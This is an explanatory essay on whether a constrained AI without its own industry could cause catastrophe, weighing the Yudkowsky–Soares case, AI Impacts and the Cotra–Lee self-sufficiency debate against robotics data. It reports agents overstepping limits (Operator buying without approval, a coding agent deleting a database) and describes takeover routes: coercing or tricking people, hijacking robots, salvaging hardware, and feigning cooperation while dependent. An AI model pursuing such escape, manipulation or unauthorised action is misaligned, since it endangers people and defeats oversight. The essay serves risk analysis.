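# Can a tightly constrained AI with no industry of its own cause a catastrophe, and would one failure be enough?

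## What is the claim that a constrained AI without factories is safe, and what is the reply?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much harm an AI system could do while human beings still run the physical world. Computers need electricity, spare parts and, every few years, new chips. People operate the power plants, mines, factories, transport and repair services that provide these, which together make up AI's industrial base. People also place external limits, called constraints, on where each system runs, what it can reach and what it may do without approval. Some writers conclude from human control of industry, from the constraints, or from both that AI cannot cause a catastrophe, or at least not soon. Others answer that an AI can do terrible damage using industry and people that are not its own, that constraints fail, and that a single system out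 of control would be enough.

Much of the recent debate concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They argue that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI smarter than humanity, everyone on Earth will die. The debate also covers weaker systems and smaller disasters.

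### What an AI agent is and what it runs on

Today's AI systems are built around a model, which is a very long list of numbers. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, describes how engineers arrange billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures, and how an optimisation procedure then adjusts them over months as it works through trillions of words. The finished numbers are called the model weights. They are stored in an ordinary file, which does nothing on its own, but anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

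To run a model, a data centre loads its weights onto specialised processors (GPUs), which turn an input text into an output text through a great deal of arithmetic. A plain chatbot does only this. An agent is a model with ordinary software wrapped around it. The software passes the model a task and checks the output for a request to use a tool, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email. If it finds one, it runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model. The loop repeats, sometimes for hours, until the task is done or the software stops it.

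An agent's only contact with the world is through its tools, but those tools can let it do a great deal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future system that has no body but can use a computer to order materials, direct people and control laboratory equipment.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between an agent's affordances and its permissions. Affordances are the resources and channels through which it can affect things, such as an internet connection or a payment account. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. In one of their examples, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but it made the purchase, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before doing anything irreversible. That safeguard relied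 on the model's training. A constraint in the strict sense would have been outside the model, for instance in a payment system that blocks every order until the user confirms it.

People can constrain an agent by cutting off what it runs on (power, processors, replacement parts) or by narrowing its affordances and permissions. Cutting off the supply is harder than it sounds, because an agent needs a data centre but not a particular one. If its owner switches off one building, a copy of the weights can still run on someone else's machines.

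### The safety argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument for safety is short:

1. An AI system depends on an industrial base that people run.
2. It can act only through the access that people give it.
3. So, as long as it has no industry of its own and its access stays narrow, it cannot cause a catastrophe.

This is a composite. Writers tend to defend one premise or the other, and they usually claim less than line 3.

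On the first premise, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. It argued that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would probably lose too, because nobody would be left to run the grid or replace GPUs, which last about five to seven years. Perhaps the AI could learn to do all of this itself, but it would have to practise to be confident of that, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its aims.

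That argument gives an AI with long-term goals a reason not to kill everyone, but it doesn't address whether the AI could. AI Impacts grants that the argument doesn't apply to a system without long-term goals (though such a system would also have less reason to seize resources), and that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide.

The second premise is about means. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. In his view, better security at the AI company might have stopped the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book from stealing its own weights, and better security at biological laboratories might have stopped it from starting a pandemic. Cheap, fast language models could also check a system's outputs and emails continuously for signs of malice. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* adds that a rogue AI would start with "a massive material disadvantage"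 against governments and large corporations, which could also ask other AI systems for advice.

All of this makes a catastrophe harder to cause, or unwise from the AI's own point of view. The claim that the AI cannot cause one is much stronger, because it is true only if the constraints hold every time. Kraus does not claim this. He calls the case for doom unproven, but also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

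### The reply

The opposing argument has one more premise:

1. Catastrophic harm does not require owning any industry.
2. Some constraint will fail.
3. One failure is enough.
4. So an AI system can cause a catastrophe even while people run everything it depends on.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first premise in the online supplement to their book, on a page titled *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* They argue that an AI with access to users or the internet could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. Crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. The AI might also take over robots that somebody else built, or it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology lab.

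The economist Noah Smith, who is less alarmed, also accepts the first safety premise. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion in early 2026, he agrees that AI will need humans as its agents in the physical world for years to come, and for that reason he puts the robot uprising low on his list of risks. At the top he puts engineered viruses, which a terrorist with a capable AI might produce by breaking into automated laboratories. He is guessing about what such an AI could do in a lab, and says he does not know whether the scenario is possible, but he can consistently accept the premise and still fear for civilisation.

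An earlier version of the second and third premises appears in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, where Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) propose what they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security: every security system will eventually fail, and if yours has not failed, "just wait longer." Their evidence is a catalogue of picked locks, prison escapes, bribed officers and hacked computers. The claim is weak as a theorem because it gives no rate of failure and no run of successes, however long, could count against it. It is still hard to dispute as a rule of thumb, since Yampolskiy and Spellchecker could find no lasting exception.

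But the same catalogue does not support the third premise, because civilisation survived every one of those failures. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker put the failures of narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) at the same moderate level as ordinary security breaches. Their warning that a single failure may leave no chance of recovery applies only to *superintelligent* systems. The third premise therefore depends on an assumption about how capable the escaped system is, and a reader who doubts that assumption can accept every example in the catalogue and remain unconvinced of the premise. Kraus partly shares this doubt. He asks why there should be a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first one that allows no second try.

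In their strongest form, premises 2 and 3 imply more than line 4. If some constraint is bound to fail, and any one failure causes a catastrophe, then a catastrophe will eventually happen. People who find it plausible that a catastrophe can happen but absurd that one will are probably reading "some constraint will fail" and "one failure is enough" more weakly than Yampolskiy and Spellchecker do.

### Why the two safety premises stand apart

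Having no factories and being tightly constrained are separate properties, and an AI can have either without the other. An AI with its own mines, chip plants and repair robots on a sealed island, with no cable or ship to the mainland, would be perfectly constrained but would not depend on people at all. An agent with an email account, a company credit card and the right to change an electricity supplier's software would be hardly constrained, even though it would stop within days if the staff of its data centre walked out. The island is fanciful, but the second example is close to a real product description.

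Progress in robotics is therefore not evidence that constraints are failing, nor does a broken constraint show that AI can do without people. The two safeguards also protect against different things. Dependence on people removes a motive for harming them, but only for a system that plans ahead, cares about its own survival, and understands its situation. It doesn't protect against an AI that misjudges the effects of its actions, or a person who uses an obedient AI to kill. Narrow access removes the means of causing harm, whatever the motive, for as long as access stays narrow.

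That last condition matters because the second premise, that an AI can act only through the access people give it, remains true even if people give it access to nearly everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement on research aims, lists humans deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems as one route to loss of control. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) makes a similar argument about infrastructure, that very capable AI is likely to end up running important parts of the economy without any hostile act. An AI would not have to break a constraint in either case.

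### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

In this debate, "catastrophe" can mean anything from about fifty victims to about eight billion, and both arguments differ in kind depending on which meaning is used.

The lowest bar is a legal one. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) received the governor's signature on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, the dates that appear in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary. The statute's wording is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. An analysis from the California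 State Assembly has the same figures. The incident must be one of three kinds:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

At this level of harm, the first safety premise hardly matters. Fifty deaths would not stop the power grid, and in the weapons case a human does the physical work and provides the laboratory.

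A global catastrophe is much larger. Stix and colleagues cite the US Code's definition, which covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" and sets no numerical threshold. An AI's dependence on human industry may give some protection, since wrecking the world economy would put its own supply of chips at risk. How much protection depends on the kind of disaster, because a pandemic could kill a great many people and leave the power stations running.

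Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over people's collective decisions, with or without mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar outcome, permanent human disempowerment, in which people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to restore it, possibly amid continued prosperity. An AI that needs people could still disempower them, because they could keep maintaining the turbines while it governs them.

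The safety argument is strongest against extinction, the death of every human being. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, describes a self-sufficient AI as one that could keep growing its own population if every human died. An AI that caused extinction before reaching that point would soon stop running. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction. Populations are scattered and live in different circumstances, and some can adapt, so an argument for extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would *all* fail.

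The two sides can both be right, because they are describing different outcomes. An AI could need people too much to wipe them out and still be able to kill a million of them through a hired lab.

### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to sort the outcomes more finely, by looking at what writers describe when they write about loss of control. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They then placed these on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more and also stopping whatever it has already set going. (Switching off a computer does not call back a virus.) They arrive at three degrees:

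- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Operator's purchase belongs here, and so does the case of a coding agent that deleted a whole database against instructions.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this class.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as can be, and permanent. The remaining four scenarios are here, all of them about extinction.

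Deviation, in their view, falls short of loss of control proper. They draw the lower boundary at $1.4 billion of damage, an inflation-adjusted version of the $1 billion at which the US government's 2011 national risk assessment counted a cyberattack against data as a national-level event. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

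The boundary of $1.4 billion scores 62 and the $550 trillion that represents existential catastrophe scores 100, although the second sum is almost 400,000 times the first. "Bounded" therefore ranges from a costly cyberattack to something just short of existential catastrophe. SB 53's $1 billion threshold would score 61, just below the boundary, but an incident that seriously injures 51 people could meet California's definition at a small fraction of that cost.

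Because they lack better data, Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for persistence and severity, so their graph can't show the interesting cases, where the two differ. For example, a copy of a model might run unnoticed on rented servers for years and harm nobody, which would make the escape highly persistent but not severe. The distinction between persistence and severity is still sound, and better than the way they measure it. The scheme's upper two classes are also consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where loss of control means that regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

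The same report finds that experts disagree about how likely such outcomes are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that loss of control has "weak plausibility", but that conclusion does not cover disasters in which an AI does exactly what a malicious user asks.

Settling the dispute requires knowing what AI needs from people, how long it will need it, and whether that need would restrain it. It also requires knowing which catastrophes an AI could cause without its own industry, and whether people would do the physical work. The remaining questions are how much safety constraints can provide, how well they have held so far, whether one failure would be enough for a catastrophe, and whether anyone could stop a system that had escaped.

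## What does AI need from people to keep running, and for how long will it need it?

If everyone who works in energy, industry and repair stopped tomorrow, AI would keep running at first, but it would lose its supplies one after another, in roughly the reverse of the order of production. It would lose electricity within days, spare parts over months and processors over years. The loss of mining would matter last, because nobody needs new quartz until the finished chips run out. These timings are rough because nobody has tested this.

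### What would fail, and when

Data centres take their power from a public grid, and AI Impacts points out that people run the grid's power plants and replace its countless breakable parts. Operators also have to match supply to demand from minute to minute, and fuel has to keep arriving. A plant that trips may stay off until somebody restarts it, which puts more load on the others. People who argue about this online tend to guess that an unattended grid would collapse within days, or two weeks at most, which is plausible for a grid that runs on gas and coal. Some dams and solar farms could generate for much longer if something disconnected them from the failed grid. A data centre's own batteries last some minutes, and its diesel generators then have fuel for perhaps a few days.

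Cooling can fail even sooner. Processors turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat and shut down automatically when they get too hot, so a failed pump can take a hall of machines offline within minutes while the power is still on.

Even if power and cooling held, fans, cables and power supplies would fail all the time in a building with tens of thousands of machines. Software can move work away from a failed machine, so the loss would be gradual at first, and a site might run for months on a shrinking share of its hardware. A large part with no spare, such as a transformer, would probably fail and shut the site down well before the processors wore out.

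If processor production stopped, some AI would still be running after five to seven years, which is how long AI Impacts estimates a processor lasts. If the world's stock of processors had been doubling every year, half of them would be less than a year old when production stopped, and most of those would still work five years later.

New processors come from a very complicated supply chain, with only a few important firms at each step, spread around the world. An AI that inherited one intact chip plant would still lack the wafers, chemicals and replacement machines that other plants supply. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces the chain back to specialised mines for very pure quartz. Manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and chip plants use lithography machines to etch the wafers into chips. A stoppage at any of these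 steps would cut off the supply of new chips but would not harm those already in use.

If the people who supply an AI disappeared, stored fuel and spare parts would last for a while, but any knowledge they had not written down would be lost immediately. According to AI Impacts, much of the know-how behind advanced chips is unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. In his debate with Cotra, Lee asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the chip plants if every employee in the industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it could easily take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings one particular machine needs. An AI would start the same job having read more than those people, but it would have no hands to do the physical work.

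### Cotra's milestone

In January 2026 Cotra wanted to forecast something less vague than "artificial general intelligence", since people were already arguing over whether that had arrived. She chose a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if no humans were alive. This population includes the AI systems and the chips, power supply, industry and robots that support them.

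Just to stay powered without people, the AIs would have to direct swarms of robots to maintain the power lines and buildings. At first they could run more copies by making their software more efficient, but once those savings ran out they would need new mines, chip plants and power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, live with their own pollution and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's systems can do none of this.

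Her standard depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run a power plant does not count towards it while people are still running the plant. Because the standard requires indefinite growth, AI would meet it later than it could merely survive without people. A population of AIs that outlived people, lasted forty years on leftover hardware and then died out would not qualify.

Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. As an illustration, she says that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably keep running for centuries. These estimates are her judgement, not the output of a model, and they depend heavily on how quickly she expects industry to adopt the technology. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by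 more than a couple of years once the ability exists. Chip design and manufacturing are not heavily regulated consumer businesses, AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they could buy or build any parts of the supply chain that were slow to adopt the technology.

### Why Lee expects it to take fifty years

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Disagreement about how clever AI will get explains only a small part of the gap between the two forecasts. Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts there would be enough robots for it to operate.

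He starts with the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the force that will lift an object without crushing it, whereas impressive robot feats such as dancing are easy for robots because they are "just physics". Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by software than by hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If she is right, the robots being built now would become far more useful as soon as better software arrived.

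Lee also worries about upkeep, because I-beams and motors don't heal. A human body can work for decades in many environments, but a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is uneconomic, even if it worked well at first. He has seen simpler machines spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch across a campus at four miles an hour. They already worked, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Even starting from a humanoid prototype with every human ability, Lee expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

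Cotra responds to the point about tacit knowledge that training AI systems on whatever the Taiwanese technician knows would be profitable, so somebody will do it. Cotra also argues that a generally intelligent system could do an unfamiliar job badly at first, then improve by reading and by trial and error. Lee questions the profit, since a chip plant without staff would save some salaries but might not print chips much faster. Cotra answers that the benefit would come from building more plants in more places, rather than from speeding up each plant. Demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes them, and automation would let companies expand. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but isn't sure that the need for routine labour is what stops companies from building them.

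The strongest argument on Lee's side seems to be that businesses have little reason to automate the last one per cent of a job. For most tasks, a specialised robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and it needs a person only to carry over the box of parts. Businesses will therefore automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and expand the whole arrangement, person included. A factory that needs one worker per shift is commercially almost as good as one that needs none, but it leaves AI dependent on people, and no customer is paying to remove that dependence. One reply is that the calculation changes if AI makes everything else cheap and plentiful, because the person with the box then becomes the bottleneck. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such leftover jobs together, much as language models learned essay writing, coding and conversation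 at around the same time from one broad course of training.

### Robots in 2026

Lee also said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, 2026 brought some evidence against his forecast.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that has begun to count humanoids, put 2025 sales for industrial and professional use at about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) uses data from the research firm Smart Analytics Global to put global shipments at roughly 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's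 *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, but the group did not disclose its counting method, as 廖 (2026) notes in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The two research firms' figures are easier to believe because they nearly agree. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, shipped only 5,511 humanoids in all of 2025 by its own account.

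Even by the lowest half-year count, shipments nearly quadrupled in a year. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 robots to 50,000. Bank of America expects 90,000 worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, while Smart Analytics Global expects half a million in 2030.

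The robots' work is less impressive. Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work because their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. The mix may be changing, since Smart Analytics Global attributes over 70% of shipments in early 2026 to industrial and commercial uses, but robots in factories may still be on trial. BMW ran one of the best-known pilots, in South Carolina. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article, reports that a Figure 02 robot worked there for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. It did only that task, while the people around it switched between tasks and dealt with whatever went wrong. AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor* quotes a BMW logistics executive who told the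 New York Times that the humanoids are "still slower than humans".

A Chinese maker of wheel bearings uses about a dozen humanoid robots to load parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the robots need 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, where a skilled worker needs about 15, and that they took some 15,000 practice grasps to learn to hold the parts steadily. In a year they worked around 1,000 hours and loaded more than 60,000 parts. At 40 seconds a part, 60,000 parts take under 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all the robots, or some 80 hours each, about two working weeks. The article predicts that humanoids will not do welding, painting or wiring in car plants for at least another eight years.

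Robots sometimes outperform people on single factory tasks. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a robot on a seat-belt line taps holes in as little as 12.9 seconds, where a worker took about 18. Another company's robots separate pieces of slippery fabric with a 97% success rate, though only for one product and one type of cloth. That company's general manager says humanoids cannot yet run a whole production flow without people. Industry executives in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) likewise say the machines struggle once a task departs from the programmed routine. Repair work is mostly departures from routine, so this weakness matters more for self-sufficiency than the robots' speed does.

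The newer evidence on whether bodies or software hold robots back leans towards Cotra. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands are now at least as dexterous as human hands, and that the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts a robot that can assemble its own siblings in less than two years. He has a product to sell, and assembling a robot from finished parts falls far short of making the parts. But the article supports Lee on durability, since a robot that does a task once is much easier to build than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty factory.

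Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, has not changed its position. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that the fastest robot at Beijing's humanoid games ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, down from a best time of over 20 seconds a year earlier. But it says that picking up a drinks can is still hard for robots, the best demonstrations last minutes rather than hours, and nobody has found a way to give robots a worker's ability to learn new tasks on the job. It predicts that the remaining problems will take many years, perhaps decades, to solve.

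Conventional robots still far outnumber humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025, over eighty times the number of humanoids it counts. China accounts for 59% of the new installations. The number of industrial robots in operation grew by 9%, a rate that would double it about every eight years, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. This fits Lee's description of specialised arms with people around them.

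An AI could use these machines without owning them. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots, including cars and drones as well as humanoids, under hostile control. The potential for sabotage is alarming, but a hijacked delivery drone can't do the repairs an AI would need to keep running, such as rebuilding a generator.

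### Robots that build robots

Production could grow quickly from 50,000 humanoids a year to the millions that an AI economy would need if the robots did the building. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They call the note rough and say they have limited confidence in its conclusions.

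Davidson and Hadshar expect people to do the first part of the work. AI would watch manual workers through phones or other sensors, advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories. They estimate that this could double the average worker's output, triple it through better-run firms, and double it again as office workers moved into manual jobs. They round the combined effect to a tenfold rise in physical output. This would need no advance in robotics, and it would leave people more involved in production than before.

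The full loop begins when robots can do every physical job, including making more robots. The machines would multiply as a group, with some making parts for the machines that make parts for others, rather than each robot copying itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate, capital that did nothing except reproduce itself would double in about two years, and capable AI management might shorten that to one. The second is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of an excellent worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The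 cost of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and free cognitive labour from AI brings it back down to about one.

So the headline is a year. Later in the same note, however, the estimate becomes "a few years, rather than months or decades", and the difference matters a good deal, because growth of this kind feeds on itself. Costs fall as production rises. Judging by experience in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar think that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes *T* years, and the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings, then the total time for any amount of growth has a ceiling:

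n × T × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2nT

With *T* at one year and *n* at three, which is their figure for the economy as a whole, ten doublings take about five and a half years, enough to turn 100,000 robots into 100 million. With *T* at three years, the same growth takes sixteen years, which falls inside Lee's range of 10 to 20 years for the step from a working prototype to 100 million robots or more. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over when this growth starts. The feedback loop cannot start it, because until robots can do every job in the chain, the loop needs human workers and its speed depends on how many people there are to hire.

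The formula doesn't account for physical limits, and in the note's most aggressive case the doubling time eventually falls below a second. Davidson and Hadshar take a more sensible limit from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robot populations could never double faster than every few days or weeks. They don't expect shortages of raw materials to stop the process, since past shortages have led people to find substitutes or improve mining. But they acknowledge that some other kind of equipment might not get cheaper as quickly as robots do, and that this could slow growth. That caveat deserves more weight than the note gives it, because so few firms make the machines used in chip plants.

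### Starting small with salvage

All of this assumes that AI must take over something like the present economy before it can do without people. A commenter on AI Impacts' post disputes that assumption, objecting that the post never considers how an AI would try to solve this problem and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has described one possible solution of this kind.

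Suppose that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI with the abilities of a brilliant human scientist, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips and solar panels, which run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from spare parts. There are graphics processors in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions more in data centres. Solar panels last for 30 years. Byrnes thinks that processors would last for decades too if the AI kept them clean and cool, which it would have every reason to do. Students have built clumsy robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

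A critic replied that generators would break within weeks or months and the grid would collapse within days, so the AI would lose its power long before it could build anything. But the scenario includes solar panels so that the AI doesn't need a grid. Byrnes grants that many home systems shut down when the grid does, but he thinks a competent electrician could get around this with car batteries and wire, and that the AI could do the same through its robots. The critic then conceded that an AI with off-grid power could rebuild the supply chains, though perhaps "painfully and slowly". He still objected that the first AI with such abilities would probably need far more computing power than one chip can supply.

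That remaining objection is serious. A data-centre processor that draws 700 watts around the clock uses about 17 kilowatt-hours a day, and a 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place produces perhaps two. One such chip therefore needs eight or nine panels and a bank of batteries, and today's most capable models run on many chips at once. If the starting AI needs a rack of processors and a field of panels, two clumsy robots have much more to maintain while wearing out themselves. The scenario also assumes that the AI can already control a cheap robot well enough to repair another one, a much less routine job than the loading and sorting that humanoids do in factory trials.

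Byrnes argues that today's chip supply chain is complicated because competition has pushed it towards low cost, and that an AI in no hurry could choose a simpler one. Electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons, achieves finer detail than the machines in leading plants and is far easier to build. It is also so slow that making up for it would take millions of machines, filling square kilometres of warehouse. No business would do this, but an AI without competitors might. This weakens the argument that AI would have to reproduce everything TSMC and its suppliers know, but AI would still be vulnerable in the early years, when a few bad breakdowns could end the whole effort.

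### Biological machines and nanotechnology

Cotra bases her forecast on more than robots. She can imagine highly intelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might use common elements like carbon and oxygen, and multiply within hours as bacteria do. An AI that had them could do without quartz mines and most of the rest of the supply chain.

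Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology last in their sequence, on the principle that small things are faster to build. Bacteria show that self-copying machines made from abundant materials are physically possible, but not that anyone could design a version that builds power stations or runs an AI model, or how long the research would take. Lee accepts that enough intelligence would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it might take decades and an entirely different kind of technology. He points out that people have built aircraft that outdo birds in several respects but are nowhere near building a bird. Cotra finds it hard to argue that the probability is very low. That is fair, but it means that counts of humanoid robots aren't evidence for or against this route, and that a reader's estimate will mostly depend on how much they expect from intelligence far beyond our own.

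### From tens of millions of people to thousands

AI can become more dangerous as it needs fewer people to keep running, even if it still needs some. Cotra guesses, and Lee agrees, that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but she cares more about how that number falls. Nobody can secretly bribe, threaten or recruit tens of millions of people on several continents. Once AI needs only thousands or hundreds, coerced or willing helpers could be enough to keep it going.

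Cotra and Lee disagree over how few people AI could need before it is fully self-sufficient. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the work the robots can't. Lee thinks there are too many of these tasks, in too many different places, for so few people. He points out that someone has to climb the telephone pole and crawl under the floor with the cable, and that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine. He doesn't commit to millions or hundreds of millions, but he thinks thousands is far too few.

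Lee concedes more about skill than about headcount. Both of them can imagine unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces and doing exactly what an AI tells them. Lee thinks a society run this way would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Such an arrangement would remove much of the protection that comes from engineers' unwritten knowledge, because the AI would still need manual labor but no longer the engineers' experience.

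Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, from TSMC's plants to the power stations, and record which jobs people still do and which jobs machines have taken over. She would then track how many people could suddenly die without affecting the AIs. Her current figure of tens of millions is a guess.

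## Would dependence on people stop an AI from harming them?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running too, so AI Impacts concludes that an AI seeking lasting power has no general reason to do so. How reassuring this is depends on how the AI would weigh its choices and on whether killing everyone is the only harm worth worrying about.

### Objections to the self-destruction argument

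AI Impacts considers it a gamble for an AI to attack people first and learn to run industry afterwards. Better robots would improve the odds only to a point, because making chips takes more than dexterity, which most people already have. But the AI wouldn't need to know how to make chips immediately, as long as it was confident of learning before its existing processors failed.

An AI could make the gamble safer by practising beforehand, but people would probably notice. AI Impacts adds that it would be obviously dangerous for people to set such a test themselves, for instance by asking an AI to design self-copying space probes. But if a chip manufacturer used AI to run its plants, as Cotra expects, the AI would practise openly and at the company's expense, and people would see nothing suspicious.

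The AI could also keep the skilled people alive and force or persuade them to work until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because these people live in many countries and don't share an ideology, though it would get easier as the number of them fell.

Readers raised a more basic difficulty in the comments on a second copy of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI). One argued that an AI able to kill everybody in the same instant would have foreseen the problem and made itself independent first. If so, AI Impacts has shown the flaw in a plan that no such AI would adopt. Its argument would still apply to a less capable AI that could kill everyone but couldn't replace them. AI may be in that position for a long time, since destroying things is generally easier than building them.

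*One does not simply replace the humans*, another online essay, makes the stronger claim that an AI would gain more by cooperating with people than by killing them. People work for money or for a cause, and an AI could offer both. The more useful it made itself, the more hardware people would build for it. A hostile AI would also need a long time to free itself, and meanwhile other AIs would appear, some of which might defend people. The essay treats an AI that wants to save humanity as no less likely than one that wants to destroy it.

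A commenter accepted this for AIs that value either outcome for its own sake, but worried about an AI that kills people as a means to something else, because the symmetry disappears in that case. The commenter added that an unfriendly AI would willingly cooperate, but would check at every step whether it still needed to. That seems right, so years of helpful behaviour from a dependent AI are poor evidence of its aims.

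### Harms that the argument does not cover

Even a perfectly rational AI would have to spare only the people it needed. Cotra guesses that today it would need tens of millions, out of about eight billion. Those workers rely on farmers, doctors and a functioning state, so an AI couldn't just remove everyone else. But data centres kept running while Covid-19 killed millions of people. If they could also keep running through a much worse epidemic, the AI's interest in its own survival would not protect any particular person.

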